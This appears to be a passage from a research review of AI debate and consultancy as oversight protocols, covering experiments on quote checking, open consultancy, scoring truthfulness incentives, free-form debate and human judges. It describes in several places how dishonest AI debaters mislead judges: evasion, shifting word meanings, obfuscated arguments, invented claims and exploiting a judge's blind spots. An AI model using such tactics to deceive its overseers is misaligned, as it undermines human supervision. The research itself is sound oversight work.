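Kenton and colleagues conclude from this ablation that quote verification, rather than argument, contributes most to accuracy on QuALITY. That goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows, because the version with arguments alone removed both the quotes and the check on them. Isolating the check would require a version in which debaters quote freely and no software marks which quotes are real, and none of the three versions did that. The version with quotes alone also kept the contest between the debaters, since they still chose passages to support different answers. The ablation does show that GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate when it saw competing selections of quotes, and that adding the debaters' arguments reduced its accuracy.

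Other results also suggest that the check matters. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters invented more quotes. Model judges sometimes accepted quotes that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. A fake quote could therefore help a debater even with the check in place, and would presumably help more without it.

A verified quote can still mislead when its context is missing, as Orla's joke about the bill did. A debater can also attach a false interpretation to a genuine quote, since the software checks the quote but not the interpretation.

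Completeness is a harder problem, because every quote can be genuine, relevant and fairly explained even when the passage that settles the question is left out. Consultants usually misled Khan and colleagues' judges this way. The clearest thing debate adds to quote checking is an opponent who has read the same text and can detect such omissions, which software can't easily do.

A verified quote is also only as reliable as its source. Whatever a story's narrator reports is normally true for the purposes of the question, but a company's annual report can contain false statements, and the software would verify quotes of those too. In the GPQA task with a hidden text, the source was an explanation of the right answer, so quoting it accurately favoured the honest side. Kenton and colleagues warn that supervisors of very capable AI may not have a tool like this.

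### Why a random assignment makes consultancy look bad

Suppose a judge sides with a consultant 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 60% of the time when the consultant is wrong. If experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%.

Now suppose the consultant chooses which answer to defend and picks the right one 84% of the time. If the judge is exactly as gullible as before, accuracy is

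0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 82%.

The consultant argues for the wrong answer less often, but the judge hasn't become any better at telling good arguments from bad ones. In a debate, the judge always hears a case for the right answer, however the experimenters assign the sides. Kenton and colleagues accept that, for this reason, consultancy with random assignment is probably a weak baseline.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that researchers should replace it with open consultancy, in which the consultant defends an answer it chose itself. Training rewards the consultant according to how likely the judge thinks that answer is to be correct. After training, people use whatever answer the consultant picks.

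Roger's argument for letting an untrusted AI consultant choose which answer to argue for applies even to a model that would like to deceive its supervisors. If the best available case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one, and the consultant knows this, it earns more reward by arguing for the truth. Ordinary consultancy needs the same condition, and the judge must also know roughly how convincing a correct answer usually sounds, because the judge never sees the case for the other answer.

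Roger also claims that open consultancy can beat debate. In one of his examples, arguments for the truth are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary a great deal. He draws c_c from a normal distribution with mean ε and standard deviation σ, and c_i from one with mean −ε and the same σ. Debate gets the answer right only when c_c is higher than c_i, which happens about 56% of the time if ε is a tenth of σ. A consultant that can't predict the judge's reactions does best by always arguing for the side with the higher average, which is the truth.

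The example assumes that hearing the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing each one is. Khan, the first author of the QuALITY study, objected to this in the discussion below the post. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them. Much of the benefit of debate comes from this comparison, so we can't assume that a consultant arguing alone will be more convincing when defending the truth than when defending a falsehood. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, but thought that only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter. He had given a 70% probability to open consultancy beating both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY, provided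 that the consultant was trained by reinforcement learning.

### When the stronger model picks a side

Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler version of open consultancy, without training. They kept only those of their existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when it answered the question directly. For comparison, they also reused their existing debates for *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer the model would choose and the other must oppose it.

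Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without a text and 71% of the questions with images. Judges agreed with its choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate, which made them more accurate in open consultancy on the reading questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

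Kenton and colleagues found that the better set-up depended on whether the model had chosen the correct answer. Judges were slightly more accurate in open consultancy when it had, but much more accurate in open debate when it hadn't. In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes.

This experiment doesn't test Roger's proposal, because his consultant learns which answers convince the judge, while Gemini 1.5 Pro only defended the answers it would have given anyway. But it does show a problem with comparing protocols by average accuracy, because a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 88%, 84% and 71% on the three types of task while catching none of its errors.

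### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use the same problem to argue that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well on accuracy, even though it involves no supervision.

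They propose to measure how much better off an AI is under a given protocol if it argues for the truth. Their *agent score difference* is

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that. These describe two separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1.

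For example, suppose a judge gives a truthful consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying consultant's answer 0.6. The score difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The judge sides with the consultant both times, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But the consultant still scores higher by telling the truth, and training could build on that difference. If the judge believed every consultant completely, as in OpenTrust, the score difference would be log 1 − log 1, which is 0.

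Suppose that after a debate the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false answer 0.2. The difference between the debaters' scores is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. If two identical debaters write simultaneously, both are scored on the same transcript, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. The score difference then rises and falls with the judge's confidence in the true answer.

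That is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the earlier comparisons incorrect. Judge accuracy is a fair proxy for the incentive to be truthful in simultaneous debate but not in consultancy, where it depends on how often the consultant lies. Experimenters can set that rate at half, which makes consultancy look weak, or let current models choose whether to lie, which makes it look strong because they are mostly truthful. In their view, the finding that debate beats ordinary consultancy shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. The score difference needs no assumption about how often the consultant lies. It is also positive exactly when the truth is easier to argue for, which is Roger's condition for open consultancy.

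Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The debaters and consultants were stronger models, some of which could use a calculator. To avoid infinite values, the researchers replaced logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors and give a scale from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
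| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate is much better than consultancy but only slightly better than direct answering. By the researchers' formula, the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 81% on average when working alone and about 85% after a simultaneous debate.

They suggest that consultancy did poorly because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. There are reasons to doubt this. The questions weren't the only thing that changed, because consultants also had different instructions from the agents who gave a single argument. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. Khan and colleagues also found the opposite on QuALITY, where consultants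 with the wrong answer became less persuasive over successive rounds of questions.

### In defence of the fifty-fifty consultant

A researcher who had worked on the earlier consultancy experiments gave the best defence of random assignment in a reply to Roger's post. If a model is already right 90% of the time, people who defer to it get 90% accuracy without supervising it. The judge of a debate between two assigned answers starts with no such information, so a comparison with open consultancy would start debate at 50% and consultancy at 90%. The researcher wanted to know how much a judge learns from each protocol, which is easiest to see if both start at 50%.

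According to the reply, debate could also be made open. Training would reward the model for choosing the answer most likely to win, and the judge could see the model's estimated chances of winning before the debate began. A fair test would compare open consultancy with this kind of open debate. When these experiments began, the team had not managed to train debaters this way, so they had no estimates to show the judge and started both protocols at even odds. Supervisors might in any case concentrate on questions where they expect a model to make mistakes, and where the odds would therefore be closer to even.

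Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy is a useful "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work, but he thought that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative. Both positions seem right. Random assignment is a reasonable way to test whether an opponent protects a judge from a misleading adviser, but the resulting gap shouldn't be read as the benefit of adopting debate.

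### What is left of the gain

| What debate is compared with | Does the judge lack a text? | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, GPT-4-Turbo judge (Khan and colleagues) | Yes | 28 points |
| Consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo judge (Khan and colleagues) | Yes | 22 points |
| Consultancy, judge trained on human verdicts (Arnesen and colleagues) | Yes | 9 points |
| Double consultancy, same trained judge (Arnesen and colleagues) | Yes | 2 points |
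| Direct answering, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro judges (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Small or none |
| Direct answering, GPT-4o mini judge (Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues) | No | 4 to 5 points of confidence in the right answer |

These studies used different models and questions, so the rows can't be subtracted from one another. The exception is the pair of rows from Arnesen and colleagues, who used the same judge and questions for both. Their nine-point gain over consultancy falls to two points when the comparison is with double consultancy, where the judge also reads a case for each answer. Most of the gain over consultancy on hidden stories therefore comes from reading evidence for both sides. No experiment here shows how much of the evidence's value depends on software having checked it.

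Without a hidden text, the gain in average accuracy is close to zero. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped a great deal when the stronger model was wrong, but those cases have little effect on the average. Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong on 16% of the questions without a text. If a protocol lets the judge catch an extra quarter of those errors, overall accuracy rises by only four points, and the judge's mistakes on the other 84% of questions can easily cancel that out.

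## What happens when debaters can make up claims?

In free-form debate, debaters may assert anything and no tool checks their claims. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

An example with invented numbers shows what a judge loses when nobody checks quotes. Suppose the judge starts at 50% on whether Orla, the pilot in the earlier example, suspects that the station's crew are dead. If she does, the story contains a line that supports this answer 90% of the time. If she doesn't, a line that seems to support it turns up by chance 30% of the time. The debater for this answer produces such a line and software verifies it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is true rises to

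(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

Now remove the software. A debater with a false answer can write a supporting line whenever the story lacks one, so suppose such a debater has something to show 90% of the time, as often as an honest one. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%.

The line may well be genuine, but if a liar would have shown something just as good, the judge has learned nothing from it and it doesn't help an honest debater.

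These two results are far apart, and exposing only some of the inventions gives a result between them. In the second case, the false side has a genuine line 30% of the time and an invented one 60% of the time. If something else exposes two-thirds of the inventions, the false side has an unexposed line 50% of the time, and seeing such a line raises the judge's confidence in the side that offered it to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. How well free-form debate works therefore depends on how often something other than software catches an invention, and how rarely it discredits a true claim by mistake.

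### What else can expose an invention?

The opposing debater is the obvious one to catch an invented claim. Michael and colleagues expect debate to become useful as models get better at making false arguments, because an adversary can point out lies that a supervisor would miss. If both debaters have read the story, the opponent knows when a quoted line isn't in it and can say so. But a dishonest debater can deny a genuine line just as firmly, and if both sides deny whatever hurts them, the judge learns nothing from the denials. A denial does help if it shows the judge what to check and the judge is able to check it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends finding out whether a judge treats a critique as a prompt to verify something or simply as testimony.

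A liar may also contradict themselves. Unlike a true account, an invention has to be made consistent with everything the liar has already said and with their answers to whatever the opponent asks next. The judge can notice a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. This check fails if the debate is too short to expose the contradiction, or if the liar stays vague or has prepared a consistent story.

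Judges can use their own knowledge to rule out some claims, but people most want debate for subjects the judge knows little about. The judge's beliefs may also be wrong. Michael and colleagues' judges started with no strong opinion, so the study doesn't show how well debate works when judges have firm prior views or confirmation bias. A judge who can't see the evidence is especially vulnerable to made-up claims. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) has models debate questions about an image that the judge can't see, and acknowledges that an eloquent model could mislead the judge by describing things that aren't there.

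The remaining option is to check claims against something outside the debate. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for debates about mathematics and experimental data for debates about physics. They also point out that a strong model may have learned things in training that it can't easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify. People may also use the available checks badly. In one experiment, people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

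Training can make this problem worse, since debaters may learn to exploit whatever the judge fails to check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a critic seems to learn to exploit a judge's blind spots much more easily than it learns to convince the judge of the true solution.

### Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran free-form debates between people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short questions that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

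One debater defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They set the target this high because a small statistical edge over a baseline wouldn't show the clear, systematic advantage they wanted honesty to have.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. This format didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Barnes and colleagues don't report accuracy figures. They had stopped collecting judgments on a large scale to find and fix problems quickly. Their account is useful mainly for showing how dishonest debaters won.

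Most of the tactics described don't require a false fact. Dishonest debaters avoided being specific. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest side pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and asked a new question. Judges found it hard to remember which objections still needed an answer, and the debaters often repeated their most compelling points.

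Dishonest debaters could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framing. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking the framing than when they made a positive case of their own. The team therefore required both sides to present a case and let each attack the other's. A later version also let debaters argue about which answer was better given everything presented in the round, so that an honest debater could challenge the framing directly.

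The team tried to stop evasion by narrowing the debate each round. Each debater presented two to four short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and smallest dispute, much as the judge in the prime-number game tests a single number. But the short claims were ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited this.

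Barnes and colleagues give an example from a debate about an iceberg with air inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater switched between two meanings of "the iceberg" to suit each objection. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but it doesn't follow that any water spills. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make the water spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. This is difficult to explain to a judge in 250 characters, even though the concepts are fairly simple.

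The team responded with *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which objection was coming. Here the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air. If the copy answers "ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "both", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the opponent later switches meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the earlier answer.

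Cross-examination requires restoring an earlier copy of a debater, which is straightforward with a language model but impossible with a person. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues instead rewound the debate to the earlier round whenever a cross-examination answer was surprising. They say cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, but they don't report how much it improved verdicts. In the idealised mathematical version of debate, cross-examination expands the range of problems a judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

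Cross-examination makes it hard for debaters to adjust their account during a debate, but it helps less against a false account that stays the same. Barnes and colleagues expect the honest debater to beat a consistent liar by narrowing the dispute to the flaw. In a physics puzzle, this may lead to a small step that the judge can follow. But if the debaters disagree about whether a hidden story contains a certain line, it leads only to the line itself, which the judge still can't check.

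The team also worried about arguments too large or confusing for either debater to analyze. Elizabeth Barnes ran into one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she also had an argument, based on Bernoulli's principle relating a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

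The same thing can happen in a counting game like the one with primes. Suppose both debaters know the true total, but for large ranges can only estimate how it divides between the two halves. A liar who adds k to the total can spread the excess evenly, so each half is too high by about k/2 and neither looks wrong. The honest debater has to pick a half at random, and the excess shrinks by half each time. By the time the range is small enough to count exactly, the liar's figure for it is probably correct.

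Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 proposal, has since said that later oversight experiments lacked the power to detect such obfuscated arguments. If he is right, dishonest debaters may not have had a chance to use these arguments in experiments where honest debaters usually won.

### Debates about three invented worlds

In an experiment from April 2026, honest debaters usually won even though the judge could not check anything. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, including their political systems, history and unresolved problems. The model also wrote 106 questions that required combining several facts about a continent. One asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economic position relative to another's. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one.

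Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model released in 2024, read the description and argued for three rounds. They held three debates on each question, or 318 in all. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it saw only the transcript.

In some conditions, the judge could also check assertions from the debate with an *oracle*, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. The oracle classified each assertion it was given as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the description. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

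| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| One | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| Two | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| Five | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The 70B judge chose the dishonest side in only 6 of 318 debates, even though debaters could make unchecked claims of any kind about a world the judge had never seen. This is good evidence that free-form debate can work when the judge can't verify facts. The result contrasts with Khan and colleagues' ablation, in which GPT-4-Turbo was least accurate when it saw arguments without quotes.

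But the debaters may not have made up much. In the sample round the experimenter published, the dishonest debater accepts that the state's iron output overtook its earlier bronze output, but argues that the comparison is misleading because it ignores the cost of developing a new technology. Where it goes beyond the facts, it hedges with words like "likely". The honest debater cites specific facts, such as a 60% fall in a rival's toll revenue, and the dishonest one doesn't invent figures to match. A debater determined to lie could have claimed that the revenue had risen. The experimenter also said there might be better dishonest strategies than arguing for the wrong answer as convincingly as possible.

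The experiment also had no baseline in which the judge answered without a debate. Judges can sometimes guess the right answer from the wording of a question and its options, as Radhakrishnan found with QuALITY, and in this experiment a model wrote both the questions and the options. Some of the 70B judge's success may have come from such guessing rather than from the debate.

A few fact checks made both judges worse, which was also surprising. The experimenter read debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two causes.

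In about 60% of these cases with the 70B judge, the judge checked a true or roughly true claim from the honest debater, and the oracle called it false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't say whether there was a dispute. The oracle should have answered that the text didn't address this, but it answered "no", and the honest debater lost credibility. This is mostly a fault in the oracle, and a better oracle might remove much of the harm.

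In about 80% of the cases with the 8B judge, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. After the oracle confirmed the statement, the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. A more accurate oracle wouldn't prevent this, because the oracle was already right. Verified quotes have a similar weakness.

The 318 debates covered only 106 questions about three worlds, so they are not 318 independent tests. The 70B judge's increase from 6 losses to 28 is too large to dismiss, but the 8B judge's increase from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be chance. The 8B judge also ran out of room for text when it tried to ask many questions. The 70B judge made no mistakes in a subset of 39 debates with up to 20 checks, but its error rate without checks would also give less than one expected mistake in 39 debates, so this result doesn't show that many checks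 are better than none.

### Judges who could check for themselves

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges are harder to mislead when they can see the evidence, using 14 models that can read both images and text. The main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause mistakes. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, had answered 96 of them wrongly and 84 correctly. The judges saw the image, the question and GPT-5.4 mini's answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct.

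The researchers kept the answer the same and changed only its explanation. A plain explanation was an ordinary justification written after the answer. A reasoning trace was the working the model produced along with its answer. Persuasive explanations used 41 deliberate techniques, including threats. The table gives the average share of answers the judges rejected.

| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
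|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Even without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They accepted more when given any explanation that supported the answer, and a plain explanation worked about as well as a persuasive one. When a judge had called an answer definitely incorrect without an explanation, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation. It did so only 10% of the time with an empty explanation that contained nothing about the question. The judges were therefore responding to the content of the explanations and not merely to their presence.

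Judges also accepted more of the right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. To separate the two effects, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well a judge can tell right from wrong and how willing it is to say yes. If W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)],

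where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge discriminates better, and a lower c means that it accepts more readily. Applied to the averages in the table, a plain explanation lowers c from about −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern across judges. Willingness to accept rose clearly, and there was no clear average change in the ability to discriminate.

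This set-up is closer to consultancy than to debate, and the result suggests one reason why unopposed advisers are dangerous. In a debate, both answers come with an explanation, so a general increase in the judge's willingness to accept answers might largely cancel out. The judge's accuracy would then depend on whether the arguments help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and on average these explanations helped little with that. Cai and colleagues didn't test opposing explanations, so this is a guess.

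Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, and its decisions seemed to depend little on what the explanations said. Explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions. Warning judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

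### Taking away the reason to win

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes changing the debaters' goal. Two advisers that gave different answers work together to find the correct one. In each turn, they read each other's arguments and identify the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each adviser then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then the judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

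The researchers compared this with debate on 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions. They kept only questions that exactly one of the two advisers had answered correctly. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker. The debates were free-form, with no hidden text and no quote checking.

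| Protocol | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

With debate, judges did no better on average than if they had guessed which adviser to believe. They still scored much higher than with direct answering, because the advisers had already narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them right, and guessing between them would have scored 50%. Judges did better with double consultancy, even though it doesn't let the advisers reply to each other.

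Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically clear in 8 of them. Its advantage over double consultancy was less consistent. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, double consultancy did slightly better on average (59.3% against 56.5%). A judge who always accepted the first answer of the more accurate adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of the protocols, but in practice a supervisor may not know which adviser is more accurate.

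The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, then accepted their answer in 605 of 607. This works well when the advisers agree on the right answer, but when they agree on a wrong one, which the paper calls an agreement trap, the judge almost never catches the error. Stronger judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, did about three points better with debate than with disagreement resolution, apparently because they could learn from the conflict between the advisers.

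The method only partly solves the problem of invented claims. An adviser with no side to defend has less reason to exaggerate or make things up, so the method should help with models that are basically honest but argue for whatever position they are given. The researchers assume that advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest model would threaten their method about as much as it threatens debate. Such a model could invent evidence and persuade the other adviser, leaving the judge with a unanimous wrong answer.

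## Do people judge real-world claims better after a debate?

Judges in the hidden-story experiments usually started with no opinion, but people who judge claims about vaccines or aircraft often start with one, and it may be wrong. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how debate affects such judges. These judges had no software to check quotes for them, but they still chose between two options, and the researchers knew which was right.

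### Seeing the AI's answer first

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe two ways a judge's expectations can interfere with their judgment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and discount the rest. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. If a judge has already seen the AI's answer, automation bias can lead them to believe it, and confirmation bias can then lead them to discount evidence against it. Ideally, the judge of a debate wouldn't know which side the AI favours, but people supervising a real system will often know or guess.

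In their main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time. As mentioned earlier, the research made people more confident in the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

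Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list didn't help, as people who had it were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts reviewed the lists for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants' explanations suggest that several went wrong by looking for a reason to reject the answer, finding none, and taking that as confirmation. But failing to find a flaw after 20 minutes in an unfamiliar field is weak evidence that there isn't one.

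An opposing debater could supply the missing objection. Recchia and colleagues tested a minimal version of this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. Everyone could chat with the model, and half also read one argument for each answer. Accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, while the model alone scored 75%. The arguments may have helped a little, but people would have done at least as well by always accepting the model's answers.

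The same strategy may explain an earlier success. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*, people who chatted with a model did better on exam questions than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with more mistakes. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises accuracy even if people can't detect the model's errors, but it helps less as models become able to answer everything the judge can.

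### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68 with strong beliefs to be judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

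In each session, the judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which they could ask questions, they answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played the debaters and consultants.

The debaters could cite web pages. For each claim, the researchers collected reliable pages that supported the true version and misinformation pages that supported the false one. Judges couldn't open any of these pages, so a citation showed them that a source for the claim might exist, but they couldn't check what the source said or whether it was reliable.

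| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Gap in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

The 15.2 and 4.7 points in the last column are gaps between debate and consultancy, although the paper's abstract presents them as improvements for the two groups. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gaps differ because accuracy fell after consultancy among mainstream judges and rose among sceptical ones, and that difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.13).

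Judges tended to follow the consultant regardless of their own initial beliefs. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one, and 75% of those who started with the wrong answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one. The published counts imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% with a misleading one.

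The experimenters had assigned the wrong answer about half the time, so the earlier objection to random assignment applies here too. If judges had responded in the same way to a consultant that argued for the right answer 70% of the time, their accuracy would have been

0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% ≈ 70%,

the same as with debate. A consultant that was right more often than that would have beaten it.

Debate did more to stop judges from abandoning correct beliefs than to correct mistaken ones. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, in which they heard from a single adviser. But when judges started out wrong and at least 70% confident, they changed their minds in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that was not significant. Confirmation bias should matter most for these judges, and there is no sign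 that debate was better than consultancy at overcoming it.

Judges' confidence was also more reliable after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25. The average improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, a worse score than judges would get by always reporting 50%.

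The comparison between protocols wasn't randomised. All the consultancies came first, and the researchers then invited back 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Practice and selection could both have widened the gap in debate's favour. These effects are less of a problem for the seven-point rise within debate sessions, which compares the same judges before and after. Judges' initial accuracy was similar in the two protocols, so the selected judges don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19.

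### Unfamiliar science and technology

Each participant in the human experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* judged only once, which avoids the problem of practice. The experiments cover ten topics that most people know little about, including quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, but no domain experts checked them.

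One pair of statements concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, and the false one is that it funded research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants first said whether they thought supersonic aircraft existed, then chose between the two statements. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the published sample, the honest debater mentions Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the dishonest one replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. After the debate, participants chose again.

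The paper reports 507 human judgments across five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Accuracy on those 92 rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Among 80 people who spoke to a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate led 19 people to change from a wrong answer to a right one and 4 to change from right to wrong. For consultancy, the numbers were 16 and 18. Random guessing would also have improved the debate group's score, because 54 of its members started out wrong and only 38 right. But guessing would have produced about three corrections for every two new mistakes, while debate produced almost five for every one.

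Debate therefore seems to have helped, but 57.6% is still a poor result. With only 92 judges, it isn't clearly better than chance, and it is far below the 84% to 88% that people reached on hidden stories with verified quotes. People who started with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. Consultancy didn't make judges more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate (58 to 68).

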